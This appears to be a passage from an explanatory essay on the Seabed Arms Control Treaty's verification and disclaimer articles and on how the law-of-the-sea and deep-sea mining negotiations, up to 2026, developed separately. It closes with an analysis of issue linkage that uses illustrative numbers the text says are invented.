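Countries that could not reach the seabed had little use for a right to verify. Pakistan's delegate, Ahmed, said that the draft gave the two superpowers a secure system but had "very limited value for most of the other countries", according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Fifth Meeting* (1969). The draft let a party ask another party for help, but he thought this was also of limited use, because a small country would have to find a friendly, technically advanced country willing to investigate, possibly against a superpower.

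India asked how anyone could verify anything if a nuclear power did not have to disclose its activities or open its installations. When Leonard presented the draft, he had said that it implied neither duty, as the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament recorded. He later explained that ships could approach an object under the freedom of the high seas, but nobody would have a right to enter or dismantle it. Water pressure at depth would make entry dangerous to the inspectors and perhaps to the people inside, and few countries had suitable equipment. He also thought entry unnecessary, because nobody could build a militarily useful installation without unusual engineering and extensive visible support. According to FAS, the United States added that breaking the treaty for only one or two weapons would not be worthwhile.

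Some governments wanted an international body to handle verification. Czechoslovakia objected to the cost and said it was not at all clear what such a body would look like or how it would work at those depths. Leonard did not want to hand verification to the United Nations either. Mongolia's delegate, Dugersuren, noticed that one side in these debates made legal arguments and the other answered with technical ones. He asked the committee not to be "too technically minded" about proposals that rested on states' sovereign rights and security, even if they would be hard to carry out at first.

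Nepal objected to both the draft's contents and the way it was produced. Its delegate, Khatri, told the First Committee in November 1969 that the draft did not protect coastal states' rights on their shelves and that its verification clause had loopholes. He also complained that the Geneva committee had had nothing to do for four months while its co-chairmen worked on a text, which reduced the other members to "passive onlookers". The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1694th Meeting* (1969) records his suggestion that the Disarmament Commission, which was open to all UN members, should meet to work on the draft further. This would have moved the treaty out of the small forum where Washington had worked to place it.

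### What Article III gave them

Canada had put its requests into a working paper, which Ignatieff described as a checklist. It set out a sequence of observation, consultation, inspection and, finally, an appeal to the Security Council. The table compares the main requests with the October draft and the final article, as printed in NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text*.

| Request | October 1969 draft | Final Article III |
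|---|---|---|
| Notice to the coastal state before verification on its shelf | No | No, but the other parties receive notice if doubts persist after consultation |
| A part for the coastal state in verification | No | Yes, once consultation begins |
| Help for states without the equipment | From another party | From another party or through UN procedures |
| Access to a suspect installation as a last resort | No | "Appropriate inspection", usually only by agreement |
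| Appeal to the Security Council | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Protection of shelf rights | Only as part of rights under international law | "Due regard" for rights to explore and exploit the shelf |

Suppose a Swedish ship noticed a suspicious Soviet structure on the seabed 50 miles off Ireland, and all three countries were parties to the treaty. Sweden could observe it without telling Ireland, as long as it did not interfere with Soviet activities. If Sweden still had reasonable doubts, it and the Soviet Union would have to consult, and Ireland could join them. If the doubts persisted, Sweden would notify all the other parties, and those concerned would cooperate on whatever further checks "may be agreed", so the Soviet Union could refuse an inspection. Sweden could go to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union, like the United States and Britain, had a veto there.

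If nobody can tell who owns the structure, Sweden must first ask the parties in the region. If their answers do not identify the owner, Sweden may inspect the structure but must invite Ireland to take part. Oddly, a government can refuse an inspection if it admits to owning the structure, but not if it hides its ownership.

Canada got much of its sequence into the treaty, but not the requirement to notify coastal states of observation. This mattered because observation was the step foreign ships were most likely to take, and the only one they could take without involving the coastal state. The right to participate also seems to belong only to coastal states that have joined the treaty, since the article uses the phrase "the Parties in the region". If so, a country that stayed out because it distrusted foreign inspectors would have no right to take part in an inspection on its own shelf.

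### The vote of 7 December 1970

The General Assembly approved the treaty by 104 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Another 19 members did not vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* (1970). Peru and El Salvador voted against it. Ecuador and France abstained, and France had never taken up its seat on the Geneva committee.

Peru, El Salvador and Ecuador probably voted as they did mainly because each claimed 200 miles of sea. El Salvador's constitution extended the national territory that far, so the treaty would have opened most of the area it claimed as territory to foreign observers.

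A wide claim cannot be the whole explanation, though. Argentina and Brazil also claimed 200 miles, but neither voted against the treaty or abstained, and both signed it in September 1971. Both had seats on the Geneva committee, where Argentina had helped rewrite the disclaimer, while Peru, El Salvador and Ecuador had none. Having a seat may have affected how much each government trusted the text, although three votes are too few to prove it.

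Indonesia's complaint in the Assembly that day supports this explanation. The Geneva committee had admitted no observers, so the Indonesian government learned the draft's contents only when the committee's report reached New York at the start of the session. Indonesia regarded the waters between its many islands as its own. According to the United Nations record, its delegate said that no treaty should encroach on national jurisdiction "whether directly or indirectly". He objected to having so little time to consider a 12-mile limit on the zone available for his country's defence.

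### Declarations and replies

A government that signs or ratifies a treaty can attach an interpretative declaration, which explains how it understands the text, or a reservation, which tries to change its obligations. As the seabed treaty's depositaries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union collected these statements and sent them to the other parties. The US Department of State's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* and the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* record the following statements about the sea and the replies to them.

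| State | Date | Subject | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1971, repeated 1974 | Area of any future ban | None |
| Argentina | 1971, repeated 1983 | Neutrality of the treaty | None |
| Brazil | 1971, repeated with a change 1988 | Sovereign rights; meaning of "observation" | United States and West Germany, 1989 |
| Canada | 1972 | Weapons on its shelf | United States, 1972; West Germany, 1976 |
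| India | 1973, repeated 1974 | Military use of its shelf | United States, 1973 and 1974; West Germany, 1976 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Notice of observation | United States and Britain, 1975; West Germany, 1976 |
| Vietnam | 1980 | Probably rights over its shelf | West Germany, 1981 |
| Mexico | 1984 | Military use of its shelf | United States and West Germany, 1985; Australia, 1987 |
| China | 1991 | Rights in and near its territorial sea | None |

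Vietnam joined the treaty through Moscow, and neither list prints its declaration. West Germany responded to the declaration by repeating what it had told Canada, India and Yugoslavia, that a declaration could not give a state more rights than it already had under international law. Many of the other notes in the lists concern whether South Korea, Taiwan or West Berlin could take part, not the sea.

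Argentina used its declaration to hold the sponsors to the assurances of neutrality that the American and Soviet delegates had given when they presented the final draft. It quoted those assurances and said that it attached to them "the value of a formal commitment". According to Argentina, Article III's reference to the freedoms of the high seas did not favor any of the rival maritime claims, and the article mentioned rights over the shelf only because verification was most likely to affect them. The United States had no need to dispute the declaration, since it repeated assurances the American delegate had already given.

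Canada went further and declared that nobody could read the treaty as giving any state but the coastal state a right to put weapons that the treaty did not ban on a continental shelf, and that Article III did not limit Canada's right to inspect or remove any device it found on its own shelf. The United States replied that it agreed with what it called the declaration's premise, that the treaty left existing rights over activities that it did not ban unaffected. It did not say what those rights were, but it pointed to the preamble's words about the freedoms of the high seas. Each government could therefore accept the exchange without giving anything up.

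India cited Article IV as its assurance that the treaty did not affect the law of the sea. It then declared that no other country could use its continental shelf for military purposes, claimed the right to destroy any device it found there, and said that its accession was based on this position. The United States repeated the answer it had given Canada, but added that a coastal state's rights over its shelf were exclusive only for exploring and exploiting natural resources. India restated its view in January 1974 and the United States restated its own in June, and both remained parties to the treaty.

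### Which disputes could Article IV hold?

India and the United States disagreed about the law of the sea, and Article IV left that disagreement outside the treaty. India could therefore join the weapons ban without either government persuading the other. If the treaty had required the parties to agree on the military use of the continental shelf, one of them would probably have stayed out.

Unlike the others, Yugoslavia's declaration concerned the treaty's own procedure. Yugoslavia claimed that Article III obliged a state to notify the coastal state before observing anything on the seabed from the waters above the coastal state's continental shelf. Canada had asked for such a rule in 1969, and the negotiators had left it out. The United States had agreed with part of what Canada and India said, but it joined Britain in rejecting Yugoslavia's declaration as an interpretation. In case Yugoslavia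 meant it as a reservation, they added that it was incompatible with the treaty's purpose and had come too late, four months after ratification.

Brazil's declaration raised both kinds of dispute. In 1971 it said that the treaty did not prejudice its sovereign rights in the sea next to its coast, without saying how far that area extended. When it ratified in 1988, it described those rights as "in accordance with" the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. Between those dates, governments had negotiated new maritime zones in a separate forum, and Brazil could adjust its position without any change to the arms treaty. This is good evidence that the disclaimer worked as intended.

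The other half of Brazil's declaration hardly changed in those seventeen years. Brazil understood "observation" to mean only what a ship might see in the normal course of navigation, so the treaty would not cover a ship that went to a site to look at it. The United States replied in 1989 that observers did not have to be passing by and that a coastal state could not restrict them on its own authority. West Germany also rejected Brazil's definition. Article IV could not settle this dispute, because the parties disagreed about what they had agreed to in Article III.

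Mexico's declaration also went beyond the law of the sea by reserving the right to inspect and destroy any military equipment on its continental shelf, including nuclear weapons. The United States agreed that no party could put nuclear weapons there, but said that Article III required consultation before inspection and that the treaty did not deal with removal or destruction. On conventional equipment, the United States repeated that coastal states had only limited rights, mainly economic ones.

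Article IV only prevents the treaty itself from affecting states' legal claims. Leaving a diplomatic note unanswered could still count as acquiescence, so governments had reason to restate their claims in declarations even if they trusted the clause. This explains why the United States kept answering notes that it might otherwise have ignored. The clause did not end the argument, but Canada, India, Mexico and Brazil still joined the treaty.

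The disclaimers did less to reassure the countries that had doubted the text from the start. Neither the American nor the British list of signatories and parties includes Peru, El Salvador, Ecuador or Indonesia.

### Has a dispute ever tested the treaty?

No party appears, from public records, to have formally demanded consultation under Article III or taken a suspected violation to the Security Council. The parties held review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989. FAS reports that the first found the treaty had proved effective, the second called it important and effective, and the third confirmed those findings.

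These findings are weaker evidence than they seem. Even the Pentagon had conceded in 1968 that such a ban would not affect any planned weapon. A treaty can easily go unbroken when its strongest parties do not want to do what it forbids, and its verification article is then rarely needed.

Disputes are more likely over equipment that the treaty does not ban. If India found a foreign listening device on its continental shelf and destroyed it, the owner would probably accuse India of interfering with the freedom of the high seas, and India would cite its rights over the shelf. The arms treaty would not settle which side was right.

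The verification dispute could arise even if no weapon were present. A foreign ship might go to examine an installation on Brazil's continental shelf, beyond the 12-mile zone, and a Brazilian patrol boat might order the ship to leave. Both captains could claim to be following Article III.

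## What became of the common-heritage talks once weapons were dealt with elsewhere?

The talks in New York grew into a conference on the whole law of the sea. In 1982 it produced a treaty that made the deep seabed a common heritage and created an agency to license mining there. The United States rejected the mining rules. Governments rewrote them in 1994 to meet its objections, but the United States has still not joined the treaty. In November 2026 no company was mining the deep seabed commercially, the agency had not finished its rules for mining, and the American government was considering an application to start mining under American law alone.

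### The votes of 1968 and 1969

The UN General Assembly voted on the developing countries' separate resolution on international machinery on 21 December 1968. In it, the Assembly asked only for a study of how to establish an agency "in due time", but 9 countries voted against it and 25 abstained, according to the United Nations voting tables, although none had voted against the committee.

A year later the Assembly adopted four more resolutions on the seabed, with these votes in the United Nations tables:

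| Resolution of 15 December 1969 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2574 A: ask governments whether they want a law-of-the-sea conference | 65 | 12 | 30 |
| 2574 B: ask the Seabed Committee for a draft declaration of principles | 109 | 0 | 1 |
| 2574 C: study an agency with power to regulate and control mining | 100 | 0 | 11 |
| 2574 D: stop all exploitation until a regime exists | 62 | 28 | 28 |

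The last of these, the moratorium, divided the Assembly most. The adopted text (UN General Assembly, 1969) declares that until there is an international regime, states and persons "are bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that no claim to any part of the area "shall be recognized". Pardo had wanted a moratorium in 1967, but Malta did not support this one. The text set no boundary for the area, so a government could obey it and still mine part of the deep seabed by first extending its jurisdiction there. Malta's delegate, Gauci, told the First Committee that the draft would penalise states that had not yet made claims.

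Canada, Norway and the United States thought a moratorium might encourage wider claims, and Britain and Japan wanted a boundary agreed first. Sweden voted in favour, but said this did not mean recognising excessive claims to territorial sea. The critics were right that a moratorium could encourage wider claims. Dozens of countries did claim 200 miles over the next decade, but mainly for fish and oil, and they would probably have done so without any resolution.

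The words "are bound" were also too strong for a resolution that could only recommend. The law firm Nossaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969), which sent the UN press release on the committee's votes to colleagues in the American Bar Association, noted the polarisation between developed and developing countries. It also noted that the United States intended to treat the resolutions as "important questions", which need two-thirds of the votes cast in the full Assembly. The committee's vote on the moratorium, 52 to 27, would have fallen just short. The Assembly voted 62 to 28, with two more votes in favour than required.

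The vote on a conference had the more lasting effect. Malta had proposed asking governments about a conference to define where the deep seabed began. A group of African, Asian and Latin American countries proposed an amendment to extend the conference to the high seas, the continental shelf, the territorial sea, the contiguous zone and fishing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Malta voted against the amendment in the First Committee, but it passed by 56 votes to 25.

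The American delegate, Christopher Phillips, objected that an "omnibus" conference would take years to prepare and would delay a definition of the area. He was right about the delay, but speed was not the only American concern. Stevenson had warned three months earlier that one big conference would weaken the American bargaining position. Developing countries in New York were combining the other maritime questions while the superpowers dealt with weapons separately in Geneva.

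### The Declaration of Principles

On 17 December 1970, ten days after it approved the arms treaty, the Assembly adopted the Declaration of Principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and the Soviet Union abstained.

The Declaration restored much of what Malta had lost in 1967. It calls the deep seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind. No state or person may appropriate any part of the area, or acquire rights there that conflict with the future regime. That regime is to be based on a "generally agreed" treaty and to share the benefits equitably, with particular regard for developing countries, but the Declaration does not describe the agency that would distribute them.

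In a preamble passage that has since become more important, the UN General Assembly (1970) recognised that the existing law of the high seas had no substantive rules for exploring the deep seabed or exploiting its resources. If so, a company could not simply rely on the freedom of the high seas to mine there, although American officials now argue that it can. The passage is not conclusive, because an absence of rules could also mean an absence of prohibitions, but it is awkward for the United States, which voted for it.

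On the same day, the Assembly called a conference for 1973 with the wide agenda that the developing countries had asked for, including passage through straits. It enlarged the Seabed Committee to 86 members and told it to prepare the conference. The resolution's preamble describes the problems of the oceans as closely interrelated and needing to be treated as a whole, although the Assembly had already approved a separate treaty on seabed weapons.

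### Submarines, fish and nodules in one package

More than 150 countries took part in the conference, which met from 1973 to 1982. Delegates agreed to vote only after every effort to reach consensus had failed. They also treated the draft convention as a package deal, in which no article was final until all of them were. The finished text allows almost no reservations, so a country could not join and leave out the parts it disliked. The arms treaty had taken the opposite approach, using a disclaimer to keep arms control separate from law-of-the-sea questions.

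The maritime powers wanted free passage for their warships, submarines and aircraft. Coastal states wanted the fish and minerals out to 200 miles, and the developing countries as a group wanted a strong mining agency. No part of the treaty was final on its own, so the United States could not get articles on straits without a treaty that also covered mining.

The Joint Chiefs had feared that 12-mile territorial seas would close straits such as Gibraltar to submerged submarines and military aircraft. The Convention sets a 12-mile maximum but creates a right of "transit passage" through straits used for international navigation. Ships and aircraft may pass in their normal mode, which the maritime powers interpret as allowing submarines to stay submerged. Coastal states may not suspend this right.

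Coastal states received a 200-mile exclusive economic zone, in which they control fishing and other resources but other countries keep freedom of navigation and overflight. President Clinton later asked the Senate for consent to join the convention, in a message printed in the US Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994). The first benefit he named was preserving the US military's right to use the world's oceans. The resource talks had therefore come to cover the navy's interests again, through rules on passage rather than limits on weapons.

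### The mining regime in Part XI

Part XI of the Convention covers the Area, the seabed beyond the continental shelves of coastal states. It declares the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind and puts mining there under the International Seabed Authority. The Authority has an Assembly of all its members, a 36-member Council that takes most of the executive decisions, and a planned mining company called the Enterprise.

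Private and state companies could mine too, under what was known as the parallel system. A company sponsored by a member state would explore an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would give the company a contract for one half and reserve the other for the Enterprise or a developing country. Poorer countries would thus get a mine site that rich countries had already explored.

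The Enterprise needed equipment and money to mine its site. The 1982 text therefore required contractors to sell it their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the technology on the open market, and required member states to finance its first mine. The text also limited seabed production, using a formula based on world nickel consumption, to protect countries that exported the same metals from mines on land. Pardo had raised the danger to these exporters in 1967.

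The Reagan administration reviewed the draft in 1981 and decided it could not accept these terms. It objected to compulsory sales of technology and to production limits, and thought the United States would have too little influence in the Council. It also objected to a clause that would let a review conference, held fifteen years after commercial mining began, eventually impose amendments on countries that had not agreed to them.

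The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among those abstaining. According to the Secretary of State's report in the US Senate document, similar objections kept every other major industrialised country from joining.

The United States kept the rest of the package, however. Clinton's message describes a policy, in place since 1982, of following the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the oceans and encouraging other countries to do the same. Washington treated the rules on passage as customary law, which it could rely on without joining the Convention. Developing countries objected that no country could take the navigation rights and refuse the mining regime. But many of them were claiming 200-mile zones before the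 Convention came into force, so they were also relying on parts of it as custom.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By the early 1990s, the Convention was close to the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all of them from developing countries. It would soon take effect without most of the countries that had mining companies or could pay for the Authority. The Secretary-General had started informal talks on Part XI in 1990, and on 28 July 1994 the Assembly voted 121 to none, with 7 abstentions, to adopt an agreement changing Part XI.

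| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| American influence | No guaranteed seat on the Council | A guaranteed seat, and a consensus of major contributors for financial decisions |
| Mining technology | Compulsory sale to the Enterprise in some cases | No compulsory sale |
| Production | A ceiling | No ceiling |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and the United States and a few allies can block its start |
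| Holders of US exploration licences | No guaranteed terms | Terms at least as good as the best given to earlier claimants |

The principle of common heritage, the ban on appropriation, the Authority and the reserved sites survived, but most of the measures for getting developing countries into the mining business did not. The Secretary of State attributed the change to the end of the Cold War and a growing reliance on free markets. Weak demand for nodules must also have made it easier, because the developing countries were giving up a share of profits that did not exist.

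The United States signed the agreement the day after its adoption, and Clinton sent it and the Convention to the Senate in October 1994. The interested departments and agencies, which had quarrelled over the seabed for much of the 1960s, all supported them. The full Senate has never voted on either.

### The mining code and the American licences

Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the Authority has 172 members and has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. Seventeen of the contracts cover 1.23 million square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico. Exploration contracts do not allow commercial mining. The Authority needs a mining code to permit it, and its members have been negotiating one for more than a decade.

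In March 2026 the International Seabed Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted the mining code finished by the end of the year. A campaigner quoted in Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* counted more than 30 open disagreements in the draft. The Council met that month without settling them. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists benefit-sharing among the unresolved issues, along with liability and compensation for environmental damage. Members have thus not agreed how to divide the proceeds of the common heritage, 56 years after the Declaration promised an equitable share.

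The annual session ended in the summer with no code, blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reported. More than 45 countries now want a moratorium, mainly because of the risk to life on the ocean floor. In 1969, supporters of a moratorium wanted instead to stop rich countries from getting there first.

The United States has its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress passed as an interim measure while the conference was still negotiating. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued four exploration licences in 1984, and Lockheed Martin still holds two of them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, with a single environmental study, as Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep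 Seabed Mining Regulations* explains.

The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its first application of 2025. Parts of this area overlap with exploration contracts that the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold from the Authority, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Alberts and Alegría also found American applications for areas that the Authority had reserved for future mining and the benefit of developing countries. If the United States permitted mining there, companies could take the sites that the parallel system was meant to give poorer countries.

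It is unclear how soon mining could begin. The Metals Company said on 9 November 2026 that it expected NOAA's decision on both the licence and the permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). In August, the company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) had listed the remaining steps as certification, a draft environmental impact statement with public comment, and a final decision. Amanda van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a newsletter that favours the industry, quotes a slower timetable from a senior NOAA official, who promised the first certification for commercial mining within two months and the first permit within twelve. On that timetable, December might bring only the certification.

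NOAA holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, which each country must exercise with reasonable regard for the interests of others. The United States never joined the Convention, so Part XI does not bind it as a treaty. The Authority and the European Commission dispute the American position. Their best argument is that the ban on appropriation has become customary law, since 171 countries and the European Union have accepted it and the United States voted for the Declaration. The United States answers that it has asserted the freedom to mine since at least 1980, and that a country that consistently objects to a custom while it is forming does not have to follow it. That answer is stronger on mining than on ownership of the seabed, which the United States does not claim.

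Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the dispute over who may mine does not affect a country's duties to prevent pollution. In his view, customary law requires even a non-party to the Convention to assess the environmental impact beforehand and exercise due diligence. He separates the Convention's environmental rules from its mining bargain, much as Washington has done with the rules on navigation. He also points out that sediment clouds from mining would drift beyond any licensed area, so a permit for one site could affect contractors and wildlife at others.

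The Authority has no power over NOAA, but it can put pressure on companies that hold its contracts. Its legal commission opened an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries had broken their contracts. The subsidiaries sued, and on 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal in Hamburg ordered the Authority to give them the information they had requested and treat them fairly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) describes this as the chamber's first contentious case. The orders are procedural and do not decide whether the companies broke their contracts.

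Opponents are also using American courts. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying another of the company's applications, this one for exploration only. In *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), one of the plaintiffs, the Center for Biological Diversity, accuses the agency of withholding documents from public review.

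### What are peaceful purposes?

Malta's original item would have reserved the seabed "exclusively for peaceful purposes", and every later text repeated the phrase without defining it. Governments therefore kept disagreeing about whether it rules out all military use or, as the United States had argued in 1968, only aggressive use.

Article 88 of the 1982 Convention reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes, and Article 141 opens the Area to use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Article 301, headed "Peaceful uses of the seas", requires parties to refrain from any threat or use of force that would violate the UN Charter.

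Supporters of the stricter reading can point to the word "exclusively" in Article 141, which does not appear in Article 88. Since navies use the high seas, the extra word may set a higher standard for the seabed. They can also cite the Antarctic Treaty, which allows only peaceful use and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. But that treaty supports the other side at least as much, because its drafters would hardly have needed to list those bans if "peaceful" already excluded everything military. The law-of-the-sea Convention has no such list.

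The heading of Article 301 also supports the American reading, because it connects peaceful use with the Charter's ban on aggression. The Convention's dispute procedure supports it too, because a party may exclude disputes about "military activities" from binding settlement. That option would make little sense if all military activities at sea were illegal. A 1985 UN study of the naval arms race also concluded that the Convention does not prohibit military activities that are consistent with the Charter.

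At the law of the sea conference in 1976, Ecuador wanted the peaceful-purposes clause to mean complete demilitarisation. The American delegate replied that specific limits on military activity would need a detailed arms control agreement, and that the conference had not been given that task and was not prepared for it. The United States had used the same argument in 1968 to move the weapons question to Geneva.

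The Convention also removed Nitze's worry about an international agency controlling the seabed under an American defensive system. Part XI gives the Authority control over "activities in the Area", which Article 1 defines as exploring for and exploiting resources, so the Authority cannot order a navy to remove a listening device. Malta had wanted a broader agency, and in 1969 Gauci complained that the proposed study of machinery covered only one part of the problem.

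Even if another country sued over the device, the disagreement about "exclusively" may never reach a judge, because the device's owner might have excluded military disputes in advance. The Secretary of State recommended in 1994 that the United States exclude such disputes on joining.

### The promise in Article V

States that wanted a wider ban could also rely on Article V of the Seabed Arms Control Treaty, which commits the parties to continue negotiating in good faith on further measures to prevent an arms race on the seabed. The Soviet draft of August 1969 had mentioned this aim only in the preamble, so giving it a separate article was a gain for countries such as Sweden. But the article sets no deadline and names no weapon or device for the next agreement to cover.

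The review conferences found little progress on further seabed arms control. In 1977 the parties asked the Geneva committee to consider further measures promptly, in consultation with them and taking new technology into account. The conferences of 1983 and 1989 sent similar requests to the committee's successors. None of these requests led to serious negotiations on a second treaty. The parties have not held a review conference since 1989.

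Article V does not oblige the parties to reach an agreement, so failing to reach one would not in itself breach it. It is much more doubtful that they "continued" negotiations in any meaningful sense. The United States did not want to discuss its listening devices, and the subject was easy to postpone because there were no nuclear weapons on the seabed. Countries that had accepted a partial ban as a first step had no way to force a second.

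Having two forums also made postponement easier. At the law-of-the-sea conference, the United States could answer that military limits belonged in arms control talks. At those talks, in Geneva, every decision needed the agreement of the countries whose navies would be affected.

### Did the split cost developing countries bargaining power?

There is a good case that separating the arms talks weakened developing countries' bargaining position on seabed resources. The superpowers wanted the General Assembly to approve their arms treaty, and developing countries might have withheld that approval until the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a moratorium or an agency with real powers. Instead, most developing countries voted for the treaty and received nothing on resources in exchange, although the Declaration followed ten days later.

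Developing countries may have lost more by giving up control over demilitarisation. The American navy badly wanted to keep its listening devices, so dropping the demand for a complete ban had bargaining value. The Soviet Union made that concession in Geneva in return for a 12-mile zone. If the weapons question had stayed in New York, developing countries could have tried to trade the same concession for a stronger mining regime.

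The arms treaty offered little leverage over the United States, because the Joint Chiefs had never wanted it and would have been pleased to see the Assembly hold it up. A threat to demilitarise the seabed by resolution was not much stronger, because the resolution would have been only a recommendation, which the United States could have ignored with some embarrassment.

Within a few years, developing countries also had a better bargaining chip in passage through straits. The navy cared far more about straits than about a ban on nuclear mines, and the package deal tied straits to mining. The 1982 text suggests that this gave developing countries considerable power, since it included the Enterprise, compulsory sales of technology and the production ceiling, all over American objections. It is hard to see what more they would have won on minerals by keeping nuclear weapons in the same negotiation.

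Developing countries' later losses in the common-heritage talks had causes other than the separate handling of weapons. Some coastal developing countries wanted 200-mile zones, which took most of the fish and offshore oil out of any common heritage and left landlocked countries with a share of only the nodules. Nobody found a way to mine the nodules profitably. The United States could also send its submarines through Gibraltar without joining the Convention, because the states along a strait would have had to stop the submarines to enforce the bargain.

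The split probably did developing countries little harm on minerals. It hurt them more on military use, where they gave up the chance to bargain over uses other than weapons of mass destruction and got Article V instead. This judgement depends on a guess about how the United States would have behaved in a single negotiation. It might have made concessions to protect its listening devices, or it might have walked out in 1970 instead of 1982.

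## When does separating issues make agreement easier?

Separating two issues makes agreement easier when a government with a veto would lose more on one issue than it would gain on the other. If it would gain more than it lost, a combined deal is still possible, and separation mainly helps the government that wants only one part of the deal. Economists and political scientists study these choices as issue linkage, the practice of making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another.

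### Threats and trades

A government that is strong in one field can use linkage to win concessions in another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought most highly publicised proposals for linkage had this motive. They drew on the economic theory of exchange to add a reason for linkage that benefits both sides. Suppose one agreement would help country A a lot and hurt country B a little, and another would do the opposite. Each country would reject the agreement that hurts it, but both would accept the pair because each gains more from one agreement than it loses from the other.

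Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, a range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or give the stronger side a one-sided gain. He applied the same analysis to adding and removing parties, and warned that unforeseen connections between issues could make the predicted effects wrong. Sending the question of seabed weapons to Geneva took resources off the agenda and left about a hundred governments without a seat.

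Sebenius's later book, *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), argues that governments could agree on the financial terms for deep-sea mining because their values and expectations differed. For instance, a government that expects mining to lose money can promise a share of the profits, at little expected cost, to one that expects large profits. The United States later rejected the agreement they reached, so differences that help negotiators finish a text may not be enough to keep a new administration's support.

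Haas (1980) argued in *Why Collaborate?* that governments come to link issues by redefining them as their knowledge and objectives change. Pardo tried to link weapons, jurisdiction and wealth in 1967 by presenting them as one problem, but governments went on to negotiate two treaties.

### A ban and a resource regime in numbers

The numbers below are invented. They show what each side would gain or lose compared with having no agreement. Either side can block any proposal.

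| Proposal | Great powers | Other states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons ban alone | +2 | +1 | Both accept |
| Resource regime alone | −1 | +4 | Great powers refuse |
| Ban and regime together | +1 | +5 | Both gain, but the great powers would rather have the ban alone |
| Ban and a costlier regime (−3) together | −1 | +5 | Great powers refuse, and there is no ban either |

If the two sides negotiate the issues separately, only the ban passes, and the great powers gain 2 while the other states gain 1. Combining the issues in a package would raise the total gain from 3 to 6 but reduce the great powers' gain to 1, so they will accept the package only if they cannot have the ban alone.

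The other states could try to force the great powers to accept the package by refusing to sign a separate ban. But they would then lose the 1 they gain from the ban, so the great powers may expect them to give in. The threat to refuse is more believable if the other states control the agenda, for example through a rule that nothing is agreed until everything is. If the great powers control it, they can offer the ban first, gain 2 from it, and then reject the regime.

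Suppose the great powers would lose 3 from the regime instead of 1. The package would leave them worse off than no agreement, so they would refuse it even if they had no other way to get the ban. By insisting on the package, the other states would get neither the ban nor the regime. If the loss were less than 2, which is what the ban is worth to the great powers, either agreement would be possible and the outcome would depend on who controls the agenda. If it were more than 2, the package would fail unless the other states added something to it.

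The parties might add passage through straits to the deal. Suppose free passage is worth +3 to the great powers and −1 to the other states, and the regime is again worth −1 to the great powers and +4 to the other states. Together, passage and the regime would give the great powers 2 and the other states 3. This link is stronger than the one with the weapons ban because the other states would lose by granting passage alone, and so have reason to refuse. The law-of-the-sea conference later made a trade of this kind in its package deal.

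The real great powers were divided about what the ban was worth. In Washington, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the treaty, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not. If the United States as a whole valued the ban at only half a point, it would have rejected the package even with the regime it disliked less. This is a reason to think that separation helped, but an awkward one for the treaty's admirers, because it implies that one of the ban's main sponsors did not care much about it.

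### Does linkage work in practice?

Testing whether linkage helps governments reach agreement is hard because failed negotiations often leave little trace. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected cases of failed negotiations over European military alliances and combined them with a database of alliance treaties. He compared negotiations in which a government had offered trade concessions with similar ones in which no government had. Between 1860 and 1945, the offers substantially increased the chance of agreement. His doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

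That is a large effect, but few of the negotiations included a trade offer. Matching similar negotiations also cannot rule out unmeasured differences. For example, governments may have offered trade mainly when they already expected to succeed.

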